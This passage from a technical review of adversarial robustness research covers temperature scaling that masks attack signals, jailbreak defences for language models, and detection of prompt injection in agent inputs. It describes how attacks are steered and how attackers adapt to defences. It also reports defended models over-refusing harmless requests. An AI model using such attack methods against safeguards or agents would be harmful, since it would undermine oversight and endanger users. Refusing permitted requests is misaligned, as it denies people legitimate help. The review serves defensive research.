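A bigger concern is whether an attacker could adapt to the masking. Yang and colleagues compared three ways of finding suspicious words, and the attacked SST-2 texts contained about 3,510 altered tokens in every case. An attack that queried each defended model separately would have made different changes each time, so they seem to have run every detector on the same attacked texts. The rare-word detector's accuracy in this test matches the main results, which suggests that those results came from the same texts. If so, they show that masking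 can undo changes aimed at another model, which is easier than resisting an attacker who can query the masked model. Such an attacker could look for replacements common enough to escape masking.

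## When measured robustness comes from extreme confidence or a weak test

The largest gains in Wang and Lin's benchmark came from temperature scaling, which changes how confident a model becomes. It uses no attacks during training and barely reduces clean accuracy. The resulting models may have fewer adversarial examples, or they may have just as many that the attacks fail to find.

Most attacks on text classifiers, including TextFooler, use the model's confidence to choose their changes. If that confidence is almost the same for every text, it can't guide the search.

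### How temperature hides the signal

A classifier's last layer computes one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / sum over all labels i of exp(l_i / T)

Here l_c is the logit of label c and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A temperature below 1 pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and a temperature above 1 brings them closer together. The label with the highest logit has the highest probability at every temperature, so changing T can't change the model's predictions.

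With two labels, only the difference between the logits matters. Suppose that for the review "a charming comedy", a model's logit for "positive" is 3.0 higher than its logit for "negative".

| Version of the review | Difference in logits | Confidence at T = 1 | At T = 0.01 | At T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 95.3% | 100% | 50.075% |
| Without "charming" | 1.0 | 73.1% | 100% | 50.025% |
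| Without "comedy" | 2.8 | 94.3% | 100% | 50.070% |

At a temperature of 1, deleting "charming" lowers the model's confidence by 22 points and deleting "comedy" lowers it by 1, so an attacker knows to target "charming" first. At a temperature of 0.01, neither deletion visibly changes the confidence.

Suppose that changing the review to "a quaint farce" would make the difference −0.2. The model would answer "negative" at all three temperatures, so the adversarial example exists in every case. But at temperature 0.01, replacing only "charming" leaves confidence at 100%, just as a useless replacement would, so the attacker can't tell that this replacement is half of a successful attack.

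The signal disappears because computers round numbers. In a two-label task with exact arithmetic, the same replacement would lower confidence most at every temperature, and TextFooler would make the same choices. But in the common 32-bit format, any probability above about 0.99999997 is rounded to exactly 1.

### Rescaling confidence without retraining

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on DeBERTa in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They fine-tuned the model on Rotten Tomatoes, a film-review dataset that other papers call MR, and then changed only the temperature. Average confidence on clean reviews was originally 97.08%, and it changed to 99.98% at a low temperature and 50.00007% at a very high one. Clean accuracy was 88.96% in every case.

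The table shows accuracy, in per cent, under four attacks. Three substitute words, and DeepWordBug changes individual characters. The last column shows the overconfident model's accuracy after the researchers corrected its confidence for the attack.

| Attack | Original model | Underconfident | Overconfident | Overconfident, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39 | 31.21 | 37.71 | 31.39 |
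| TextFooler | 17.82 | 20.98 | 54.35 | 17.82 |
| PWWS | 20.42 | 25.17 | 59.29 | 20.45 |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11 | 32.18 | 65.60 | 21.64 |

The original and rescaled models give the same answer to every text, so they have the same adversarial examples. The entire apparent 36.5-point gain under TextFooler is therefore a measurement error, which Raina and colleagues call an illusion of robustness.

They also compared the order in which TextFooler ranked the words for the original and overconfident models. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Without rounding, the order would be identical, so rounding error largely determined which words the attack targeted.

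Underconfidence had a weaker effect on these reviews. 32-bit numbers can still represent about a dozen distinct values between 50% and the average confidence of 50.00007%, which may be enough to guide an attack's search. On AG News, which has four labels, underconfidence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 59.17%, while overconfidence raised it to 84.79%, close to the clean accuracy of 93.75%. On a set of tweets labelled by emotion, overconfidence raised accuracy only from 5.77% to 16.62%. The error varies too much between datasets for a standard correction.

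### Recalibrating before the attack

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Raina and colleagues use temperature to restore calibration before running an attack:

1. Choose the temperature that minimises the average of −log P(correct label) on labelled validation texts.
2. Divide the model's logits by this temperature and attack the rescaled copy.
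3. Test the original model on the texts that the attack finds.

Any text that fools the copy also fools the original, because the two always predict the same label. For the overconfident model, the copy's average confidence on clean text was lower, at 90.36%, which is close to its accuracy, and the entire gain in measured robustness under TextFooler disappeared.

Recalibration can fail without any obvious sign. The underconfident model's average confidence was still 50.00004% after recalibration, and its accuracy under TextFooler was 21.89%. The optimiser had probably barely changed the temperature, since the loss is almost flat when the temperature is very high. Platt scaling, a more flexible method, was unstable and raised the same model's accuracy under TextFooler to 70.33%.

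Raina and colleagues therefore also searched for the temperature at which DeepWordBug was most effective on validation texts. This brought the underconfident model's accuracy under TextFooler back to 17.82%. The search is much slower because each temperature requires another round of attacks. An evaluator can at least check that average confidence has reached a sensible level. Since any attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, the lowest accuracy found at any temperature is the one to report.

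Testing a model on adversarial texts generated for another model is a weaker check. One overconfident model had 56.54% accuracy under TextFooler attack, which fell to 18.36% after recalibration. It scored 52.47% on texts that TextFooler had generated to fool an ordinary model, so this test would have missed nearly all of the overestimate. TextFooler stops as soon as a prediction changes, and texts that only just fool one model often fail to fool another.

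### Adversarial training methods that cause overconfidence

The model in that test was trained with DDi-AT, an adversarial training method developed for images. Raina and colleagues adapted the method to text and noticed that the model was almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. They traced this to gradient normalisation, which divides the gradient for the model's parameters by its length before each update. The division in a PGD attack, by contrast, affects only the perturbation.

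Normalisation probably causes overconfidence because it divides each gradient by its length. A batch of texts that the model already classifies well produces a small gradient, but normalisation gives that batch as much influence as one full of mistakes, so training keeps increasing the model's confidence. Removing normalisation from DDi-AT lowered average confidence on clean text from 99.97% to 96.98%. Gradient clipping, which shortens only unusually long gradients, didn't cause overconfidence.

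Adding normalisation to other methods had the same effect. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes, in per cent.

| Training | Without normalisation | With normalisation | With normalisation, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82 | 47.22 | 18.79 |
| PGD | 19.92 | 58.02 | 17.73 |
| ASCC | 15.13 | 54.32 | 15.13 |
| DDi-AT | – | 56.54 | 18.36 |

Even ordinary training, which used no adversarial examples, appeared to become far more robust. FreeLB and training on DeepWordBug's texts also showed this illusion of robustness when they used normalisation. The ASCC result is less certain. Its recalibrated figures match those for training without normalisation to two decimal places, both on clean text and under all four attacks, so the two rows may not come from separate models.

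Overconfidence can also reverse the ranking of defences. DDi-AT uses PGD to find several perturbations of each text. With three perturbations and three PGD steps for each, its accuracy under the PWWS attack was 61.07% before recalibration and 23.08% after. With five perturbations and seven steps for each, accuracy was 31.68% before and 29.92% after. Choosing between the two versions by their accuracy before recalibration would therefore select the less robust one.

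Without normalisation, recalibration hardly changed accuracy under TextFooler, which went from 19.92% to 19.90% for PGD and from 19.51% to 19.50% for FreeLB. The small gains of these methods over ordinary training therefore don't come from extreme confidence.

Robustness training can improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guard models, which screen text for harmful content, to be robust to changes that keep the meaning. After this training, their calibration was comparable to or better than that of the original models with temperature scaling.

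### The same mistake in image recognition

Researchers working on images met this problem years earlier with defensive distillation. This defence trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, on another network's probabilities, then runs the trained network at a temperature of 1. To fit its training data at a temperature of 100, the network needs logits about 100 times larger, so its confidence becomes extreme when the temperature returns to 1.

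On handwritten digits, defensive distillation reduced the success rate of a standard attack to 0.45%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) raised it to 96.4% by dividing the logits by 100 during the attack and making two smaller changes to the search. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, so the defence had not made the network any safer.

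*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) found that the gradients of distilled networks were often so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them to zero. The paper then used an attack that avoided this problem and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between a network's training temperature and the size of the change needed to fool it. Higher temperatures had made the older attacks fail more often but had not made the networks more robust.

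Later work has used high-temperature training without distillation. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 at a temperature of 100 in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*. Its accuracy was 95.05% on clean images and 94.29% under PGD, compared with 0% under PGD for ordinary training. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for small changes in a different way, its accuracy was 37.32%, compared with 19.19% for ordinary training.

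Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method exploits a weakness of PGD and doesn't protect against attacks that aim for one chosen wrong label. They argue that the attack's gradients are not weakened, because they run the attack at a temperature of 1. But the gradients of distilled networks vanished at this same combination of training and test temperatures.

### Does high-temperature training make text models more robust?

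Raina and colleagues propose training text classifiers at a high temperature to improve their real robustness. With two labels, giving the correct one a probability of 95% requires its logit to be 2.9 higher than the other's at a training temperature of 1, and 29 higher at a temperature of 10. Raina and colleagues suggest that this larger gap makes it harder for an attacker to change the prediction.

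A larger gap between logits makes the model more robust only if the gap grows by a larger factor than the effect of the attacker's changes. If training multiplied every logit by 10, each replaced word would also move the logits 10 times as far, and the model would have the same adversarial examples as before. At a test temperature of 1, a gap of 29 also rounds to a confidence of exactly 100%. The method therefore creates the illusion of robustness that its inventors warn about, and its real effect can be seen only after recalibration.

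They trained DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes at a temperature of 200, with gradient normalisation to protect clean accuracy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextFooler, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96% | 17.82% | 17.80% |
| High temperature | 87.55% | 56.62% | 26.83% |

Recalibration reduced the gain from 38.8 points to 9.0. The recalibrated results varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. But accuracy also rose by 11 points under PWWS and 15 under DeepWordBug, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. High temperatures also helped when combined with PGD.

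The benefit of a high training temperature depends on the dataset. Training DeBERTa on all of AG News at a temperature of 20 lowered recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46% to 23.50%. With only 10,000 training texts, the same temperature raised it from 32.33% to 38.33%. High temperatures may therefore help mainly when data are scarce, as embedding perturbations do. On the emotion tweets, a temperature of 200 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.53% to 11.82% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.72% to 85.67%.

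### The largest gains in the 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin included two versions of the method in their benchmark. The first, TTSO, trains on every text at a temperature of 10. The second, TTSO++, is their own variant and sets the temperature to

T = 10 + 0.5 × entropy of the model's probabilities

Entropy is highest when the model is most uncertain. The table gives BERT's results.

| Training | SST-2: clean | SST-2: TextFooler | MR: clean | MR: TextFooler |
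|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.54% | 6.59% | 85.55% | 3.94% |
| TTSO | 91.71% | 41.63% | 86.02% | 35.27% |
| TTSO++ | 91.76% | 43.27% | 86.02% | 38.09% |

Wang and Lin credit the advantage of TTSO++ to how it adapts to each text. But with two labels, entropy can't exceed 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35, and variation this small is unlikely to have much effect. They also write in one passage that uncertain predictions should get a lower temperature, but their formula gives them a higher one.

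More seriously, Wang and Lin describe no recalibration. They ran the attacks with TextAttack's default settings, as Raina and colleagues had when they produced the inflated scores. Wang and Lin say that their method counteracts the illusion of robustness by softening the model's predictions. But the high temperature softens predictions only during training, and they become more extreme if the model then runs at the normal temperature.

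Raina and colleagues tested nearly the same method on the same reviews but used recalibration. Training BERT at a temperature of 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler by 4.9 points, from 21.01% to 25.88%. In Wang and Lin's experiment, TTSO raised it by 31.3 points. For RoBERTa, the gain was 5.0 points in Raina and colleagues' experiment and 35.7 in Wang and Lin's. The two teams' ordinary models also differed in robustness, so their training or attack settings can't have been identical, but this hardly explains a sixfold difference in the gains.

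The query counts fit the same explanation. On SST-2, TextBugger needed an average of 41 queries per text against ordinary BERT, 43 against PGD and 96 against TTSO. Wang and Lin treat a higher count as a sign that a model is harder to attack, but it could also mean that the search was going through word after word without a usable signal.

The true robustness of these models will remain unknown until someone repeats the attacks with recalibration. If the gain on SST-2 were as small as Raina and colleagues' recalibrated gain for BERT, TTSO++ would score about 11% under TextFooler instead of 43%. If about a quarter of its reported gain remained after recalibration, as with DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, it would score about 15%. Both scores would be close to those of the two label-smoothing methods, which scored 12% and 16% in the same benchmark.

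### Gains that seem to cost nothing

These errors can make robustness seem to improve with little or no loss of clean accuracy. Rescaling a model's logits tripled its accuracy under TextFooler without changing its answer to any input, so its clean accuracy stayed the same. On Rotten Tomatoes, high-temperature training seemed to gain DeBERTa 28 points of accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy lost, but this fell to about 6 points after recalibration. A defence can still improve both kinds of accuracy, but a large gain under attack with no loss on clean text is a reason to check the model's confidence before concluding that there is no trade-off.

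Hiding the signal can still be useful in practice. An attacker who sees only rounded probabilities can't recover the logits from them, and so can't recalibrate the model as a researcher can. Such a defence makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them, and it doesn't protect against hard-label attacks, which don't use confidence.

Some defences deliberately hide the signal that guides an attacker's search. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) alters a model's logits after each prediction so that the scores mislead the search. It also keeps the model's confidence well calibrated, so checking average confidence would not reveal the change. To measure the model's underlying robustness, an evaluator would have to attack the unaltered logits.

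## The same trade-off in large language models

A large language model writes its answer token by token instead of picking a label from a list. It can fail by complying with a harmful request, and researchers call a prompt designed to get around its refusals a jailbreak. It can also fail by letting an irrelevant cue change its answer, which researchers call sycophancy. For example, a model that normally answers 4 to "what is 2 + 2?" may answer 5 if the user says they prefer 5.

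An attacker who rewords a film review has to keep its meaning, but a jailbreak can take any form, because a harmful answer does damage whatever prompt produced it. For jailbreaks, attack success rate usually means the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer.

Large language models have no single equivalent of clean accuracy, so researchers measure how much a defence harms normal performance in several ways. They check scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and have another language model grade the quality of written answers. They also count over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests such as "Tell me how to kill a Linux process", because a model could resist every attack by refusing everything, but it would then be useless.

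### Continuous adversarial training

R2D2, the first adversarial training method that clearly made language models more robust, searched for harmful strings of tokens during training. Each attack took about 2,570 passes through the network. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed the embeddings instead, which took 20 passes.

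Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), starts from a harmful request and a harmful answer to it. In ten gradient steps, it shifts the request's embeddings to make that answer more likely. Leaving out the weights, the training loss is

−log p(refusal | shifted request) + log p(harmful answer | shifted request) − log p(good answer | harmless request)

The first term makes a refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third, the utility loss, trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it stays helpful. CAT uses seven of these conversations for every harmful request.

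The second term has no lower limit. Each time the probability of the harmful answer halves, the loss falls by 0.69, even if the model already refuses reliably. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that when training pushed this term too low, models stopped answering harmless requests, so they added cut-offs that nearly switch off a term once it is low enough.

A second version, CAPO, needs no utility data because it compares the model with its original self. Its loss is

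(h − 1/(2β))²

where h is the logarithm of how much more strongly the model prefers the refusal to the harmful answer than the original model did. With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, when the preference is e², or 7.4, times as strong as before. With β = 0.1, the target is h = 5, or 148 times. The loss rises again beyond the target, so training has no reason to go further. Smaller values of β gave more robust but less useful models.

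The table shows results for three small open models. The suffix attack searches for text to append to a request, while the rewriting attack uses another language model to rephrase the request. MT-Bench grades written answers out of 10, and the other figures are percentages.

| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | Suffix attack success | Rewriting attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
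| Phi-3-Mini, original | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5 | 25 | 40 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65 | 5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2B, original | 38.9 | 5.76 | 100 | 70 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 38.3 | 4.64 | 100 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 37.5 | 4.58 | 100 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100 | 87.5 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100 | 17.5 | 77.5 |

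Embedding perturbations greatly reduced the success of suffix attacks, although no suffix appeared in training. Fine-tuning Gemma with the CAPO loss but no perturbations barely helped, so the perturbations were essential. Protection against rewriting was less reliable, and CAT did not protect Phi-3-Mini against it at all. Each attack was tested on only 40 requests, so a single request changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

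Every defended model lost some ability. Xhonneux and colleagues also trained seven versions of Gemma with different perturbation sizes and values of β. These ranged from very robust models that were useless on MMLU to less robust models that were slightly more capable than the original.

### Refusals that benchmarks miss

A model trained with R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above the 60.3% scored by Zephyr, a comparable model without adversarial training, but it refused 23 of 40 harmless requests. Researchers normally use the chat template, the fixed text that marks a message as coming from a user, when they test for harmful answers but not when they run MMLU. The R2D2 model was thus useful without the template and robust with it, but real users' messages always include the template.

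When Xhonneux and colleagues asked 5,700 MMLU questions with the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of them. Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217, although it had answered nearly all of the 40 harmless requests. Testing a model on a short list of easy requests can therefore miss many of its unnecessary refusals.

The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it was similarly inconsistent with harmful requests. Most of the harmful training requests were commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse requests phrased as commands.

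*CHASE* (2026), which trains a defender against an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, found a similar pattern. The defended model complied with more than 60% of harmless requests in factual categories but refused more than 70% of those that used figurative language, asked about fictional characters' private details or were set in a game or story. The paper argues that this happens because the attacks often use role-play. The model had learned a cue that does predict attacks, but relying on it meant refusing many people who wanted harmless help with fiction.

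### Training on a wider range of prompts

CAT protects a small region around each training prompt, but people can phrase a harmful request in ways unlike any of those prompts. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) introduces distributional adversarial training (DAT) to cover more of these phrasings. DAT uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to generate prompts that might have led to a given harmful answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, the researchers generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 most effective and applied CAT to them. A KL penalty kept the model's outputs on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

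They prove that training on generated prompts gives a good estimate of the average worst-case loss on real ones if the two distributions are similar. The estimate is off by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible size of the loss and ε is the average distance between the distributions. With M = 5 and ε = 0.1, the error is at most 1. But nobody can measure ε for all the harmful prompts that people might write, and a loss based on log-probabilities has no natural maximum.

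The next table compares DAT with CAT and *MixAT* (2025), which trains on both embedding perturbations and attacked text. The attack with generated prompts uses a diffusion model, as DAT's training does. XSTest contains harmless requests that look harmful. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | Generated prompts: success | Four other attacks: average success | Any of the five succeeds | XSTest answered | MMLU |
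|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 98 | 50.3 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 88 | 4.3 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 77 | 2.5 | 77 | 45.6 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 32 | 4.5 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 99 | 65.5 | 100 | 74.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 92 | 8.5 | 93 | 54.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT | 75 | 1.8 | 75 | 38.8 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 14 | 2.0 | 18 | 46.4 | 77.3 |

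On Llama, DAT was far more robust than CAT without refusing more harmless requests. But almost all of the gain was against the attack that generates prompts in the same way as DAT's training. Against the other four attacks, CAT and DAT were equally robust. The same problem arose with BERT, where adding TextFooler's texts to the training data greatly improved robustness to TextFooler. On Qwen, DAT was also more robust than CAT against the other attacks, but its answer rate on XSTest requests was 8 points lower.

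When Hu and colleagues increased the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of the generated-prompt attack on Llama fell from 54% to 22%. This fits the argument of Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning needs more data. The share of XSTest requests answered stayed at about 40%, so the extra harmful prompts did not reduce over-refusal. Reducing it would probably require more varied harmless prompts.

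### Why embedding perturbations might protect against text attacks

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies this question in a simplified model. The prompt is a list of solved linear regression examples followed by a new input, and a linear version of a transformer predicts the answer for that input. During training, an attacker shifts the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. At test time, the attacker changes the last few examples themselves.

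They prove an upper bound on the error under attack. Apart from constants and the strength of the test attack, the part that training can change is

(sum of σᵢ⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

Here the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε lowers the bound, so training with stronger perturbations should help against attacks on the input.

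The same theory also shows how this can harm accuracy. In the simplest case, with one feature of variance 1, a very long list of examples and an embedding that multiplies the feature by w, the trained model predicts

correct answer × w² / (w² + ε²)

With w = 1 and ε = 0.5, it predicts 80% of the correct value, the same shrinkage as the consistency penalty caused in the earlier straight-line example. With ε = 3, it predicts only 10%. For a fixed w, the prediction approaches zero as ε grows, which makes it robust but useless. The bound also includes a constant that never disappears, so it does not distinguish this kind of robustness from useful robustness.

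Fu and Wang use the bound to design a regulariser, which they add to CAT to make ER-CAT. It penalises differences between the singular values:

β × sum of (σᵢ − average σ)²

If the singular values are 1, 2 and 3 and ε is very small, the fraction in the bound is 98 / 1 = 98. If all three are 2, it is 48 / 16 = 3.

The table gives the average success rate of six attacks, then the win rate, both as percentages. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the tested model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

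| Model | Original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 / 76.9 | 7.6 / 36.7 | 10.9 / 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 / 91.0 | 4.9 / 15.8 | 5.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 / 86.7 | 12.4 / 67.5 | 5.7 / 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 / 86.0 | 2.1 / 45.7 | 2.5 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 / 91.1 | 12.5 / 77.1 | 9.0 / 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7 / 64.0 | 6.1 / 41.8 | 6.3 / 40.4 |

CAT lowered the win rate by 14 to 75 points, much more than its effect on MMLU in the other experiments would suggest. Adversarial training seems to harm a model's ability to write a good answer much more than its ability to choose one from a list.

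Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off than CAT, but the results are mixed. ER-CAT improved answers on Vicuna and Mistral and robustness on Llama-2 and Qwen, but worsened both on Llama-3.1. The regulariser was also not the only difference between the methods, since the adversarial loss had a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight alone could explain why Vicuna and Mistral wrote better answers and were slightly less robust. Varying β from 0.2 to 1 had no consistent effect, so there is little evidence that the regulariser is responsible for the improvements.

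### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT averages the loss over all its harmful requests, so if the model is still vulnerable to only a few of them, those few may have little influence on training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) applies distributionally robust optimisation to this problem. Its method, WARDEN, leaves the embedding attack unchanged but trains the model on the weighting of the attacked examples that gives the highest loss, within a limit on how far the weights may differ from equal.

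When the KL divergence measures that difference, the worst mix has a simple form:

weight of an example ∝ exp( loss / (λ + κ) )

Here κ is a small constant for numerical stability, and λ controls how sharply the weights favour hard examples. Suppose a batch has three examples with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 3. An ordinary average gives each a weight of 25%. The hard example's weight rises to 29% if λ + κ is 10 and to 71% if λ + κ is 1. WARDEN either learns λ along with the model or calculates the best value for each batch.

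The researchers added WARDEN to CAT, CAPO and MixAT. The table shows some of the results, as percentages, for 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests.

| Model and base method | Attack success, base → WARDEN | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAT (learned λ) | 10.0 → 5.6 | 100 → 95 | 53.6 → 53.7 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO (calculated λ) | 44.1 → 20.6 | 97.5 → 95 | 51.5 → 52.4 |
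| Zephyr-7B, CAPO (calculated λ) | 22.6 → 12.1 | 97.5 → 47.5 | 58.2 → 56.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT (learned λ) | 6.3 → 0 | 100 → 65 | 64.2 → 63.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT (calculated λ) | 6.3 → 4.5 | 100 → 100 | 64.2 → 64.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT (learned λ) | 3.1 → 1.3 | 90 → 100 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

The largest gains were on models that were still vulnerable after ordinary adversarial training, as expected from the method's purpose. For Mistral with CAPO, attack success halved and the other measured results barely worsened. But Zephyr with CAPO and one version of Llama-3 began to refuse many harmless requests, while their MMLU scores changed by less than two points.

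Small differences in this table mean little. Two copies of Llama-3 were trained with plain CAT, one released by other researchers and one retrained for these experiments. Their attack success rates were 1.3% and 6.3%, and they answered 85% and 100% of the harmless requests, respectively. Undefended Llama-3 had an attack success rate of 5%, so it had little room to improve.

Too much emphasis on hard examples can make a model less robust. On Mistral with CAPO, attack success was lowest when the KL limit was about 0.1, and it rose at higher limits. Attack success was about 21% when WARDEN calculated λ for each batch, 37% when it learned λ, and 54% when it kept λ at 5. Keeping λ at 5 was worse than using CAPO without reweighting. WARDEN can only reweight attacks that the base method finds, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

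### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of prompts to which the model should respond in the same way. One prompt is a plain request, and the other wraps the same request in a jailbreak or a user's mistaken opinion.

Output-level training first records the model's answer to the plain prompt and then trains the model to give that answer to the wrapped one. Activation-level training compares internal states instead. Each layer of the network updates a vector for every token, and the loss is the average of

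‖ vector on the wrapped prompt − original model's vector on the plain prompt ‖²

over all layers and over the tokens at the end that the two prompts share. Both methods keep the target fixed.

A test on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, suggested that activations were worth targeting. Copying the activations from the plain prompt into the wrapped one raised the share of questions on which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Copying them at only one layer raised it to 65%.

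The table shows how often each trained model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, followed by its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions, in per cent.

| Model | Original | Output-level | Activation-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 |
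| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

Both methods reduced sycophancy by about the same amount. MMLU scores stayed level or improved on most of the Gemma models, but activation-level training lowered them by about 2.5 points each on the smallest Gemma model and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The source of the training answers had a larger effect on MMLU. When Irpan and colleagues trained Flash on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model, its score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, a loss that training a model on its own answers avoids.

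For jailbreaks, they kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the wrapped one, so that consistency training would not reinforce existing mistakes. The table shows the success rate of jailbreaks on clearly harmful requests, and the share of harmless requests answered in XSTest and in WildJailbreak, whose harmless prompts resemble jailbreaks.

| Model and training | Jailbreak success | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
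|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, output-level | 11.0% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, activation-level | 56.3% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, output-level | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, activation-level | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

Output-level training stopped far more jailbreaks, but Flash then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Activation-level training left refusals almost unchanged on the Gemma models. On Flash, it lowered the XSTest figure by 8 points, or 7 of 86 prompts, which could be chance. Combining the two methods gave about the same result as output-level training alone.

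Every training pair in the jailbreak experiment taught the model to refuse, so it is unsurprising that it also refused some harmless prompts that look suspicious. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would fix this, and they note that milder settings led to fewer refusals but made the model somewhat less safe. Output-level training against jailbreaks also lowered Flash's MMLU score to 85.4%, about 5 points below the original model's score in the sycophancy experiment.

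Irpan and colleagues also warn that the model may learn to ignore too much. A user's opinion is irrelevant to a sum but matters in a restaurant recommendation. SAFER showed this risk in classifiers, which it made more vulnerable to antonyms. Irpan and colleagues did not run a similar test with added text that should change the answer.

### Detecting malicious instructions

A language model that acts as an agent reads web pages, emails and other text that an attacker may have written. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) trained a small classifier to find instructions hidden in such text and delete them before the agent reads it. A false alarm removes a sentence the agent may need.

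The classifier judges each sentence by two vectors. One is the embedding of the sentence alone. The other is the difference that the sentence makes to the embedding of the user's request and the whole document. Adversarial training then minimises

α × loss on attacked sentences + (1 − α) × loss on the original sentences

The researchers made the attacked sentences by shifting these vectors in one gradient step or by asking a language model to paraphrase malicious instructions. They tested both versions on AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks, and AgentDyn, which has longer, more complex tasks. The attacker adapted to each defence over several attempts. The table shows, in per cent, the share of tasks that an agent based on GPT-4o-mini completed without an attack, followed by the attacker's success rate.

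| α | AgentDojo, shifted vectors | AgentDojo, paraphrases | AgentDyn, shifted vectors | AgentDyn, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6 / 8.0 | 57.6 / 8.0 | 36.7 / 8.6 | 36.7 / 8.6 |
| 0.005 | 57.7 / 6.6 | 57.1 / 6.6 | 26.3 / 8.1 | 26.7 / 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 49.4 / 4.2 | 50.5 / 3.8 | 24.7 / 6.9 | 26.1 / 6.5 |
| 0.05 | 44.0 / 2.1 | 41.7 / 0.0 | 7.0 / 2.9 | 3.3 / 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 44.0 / 1.9 | 24.6 / 0.0 | 6.7 / 2.4 | 0.0 / 1.2 |

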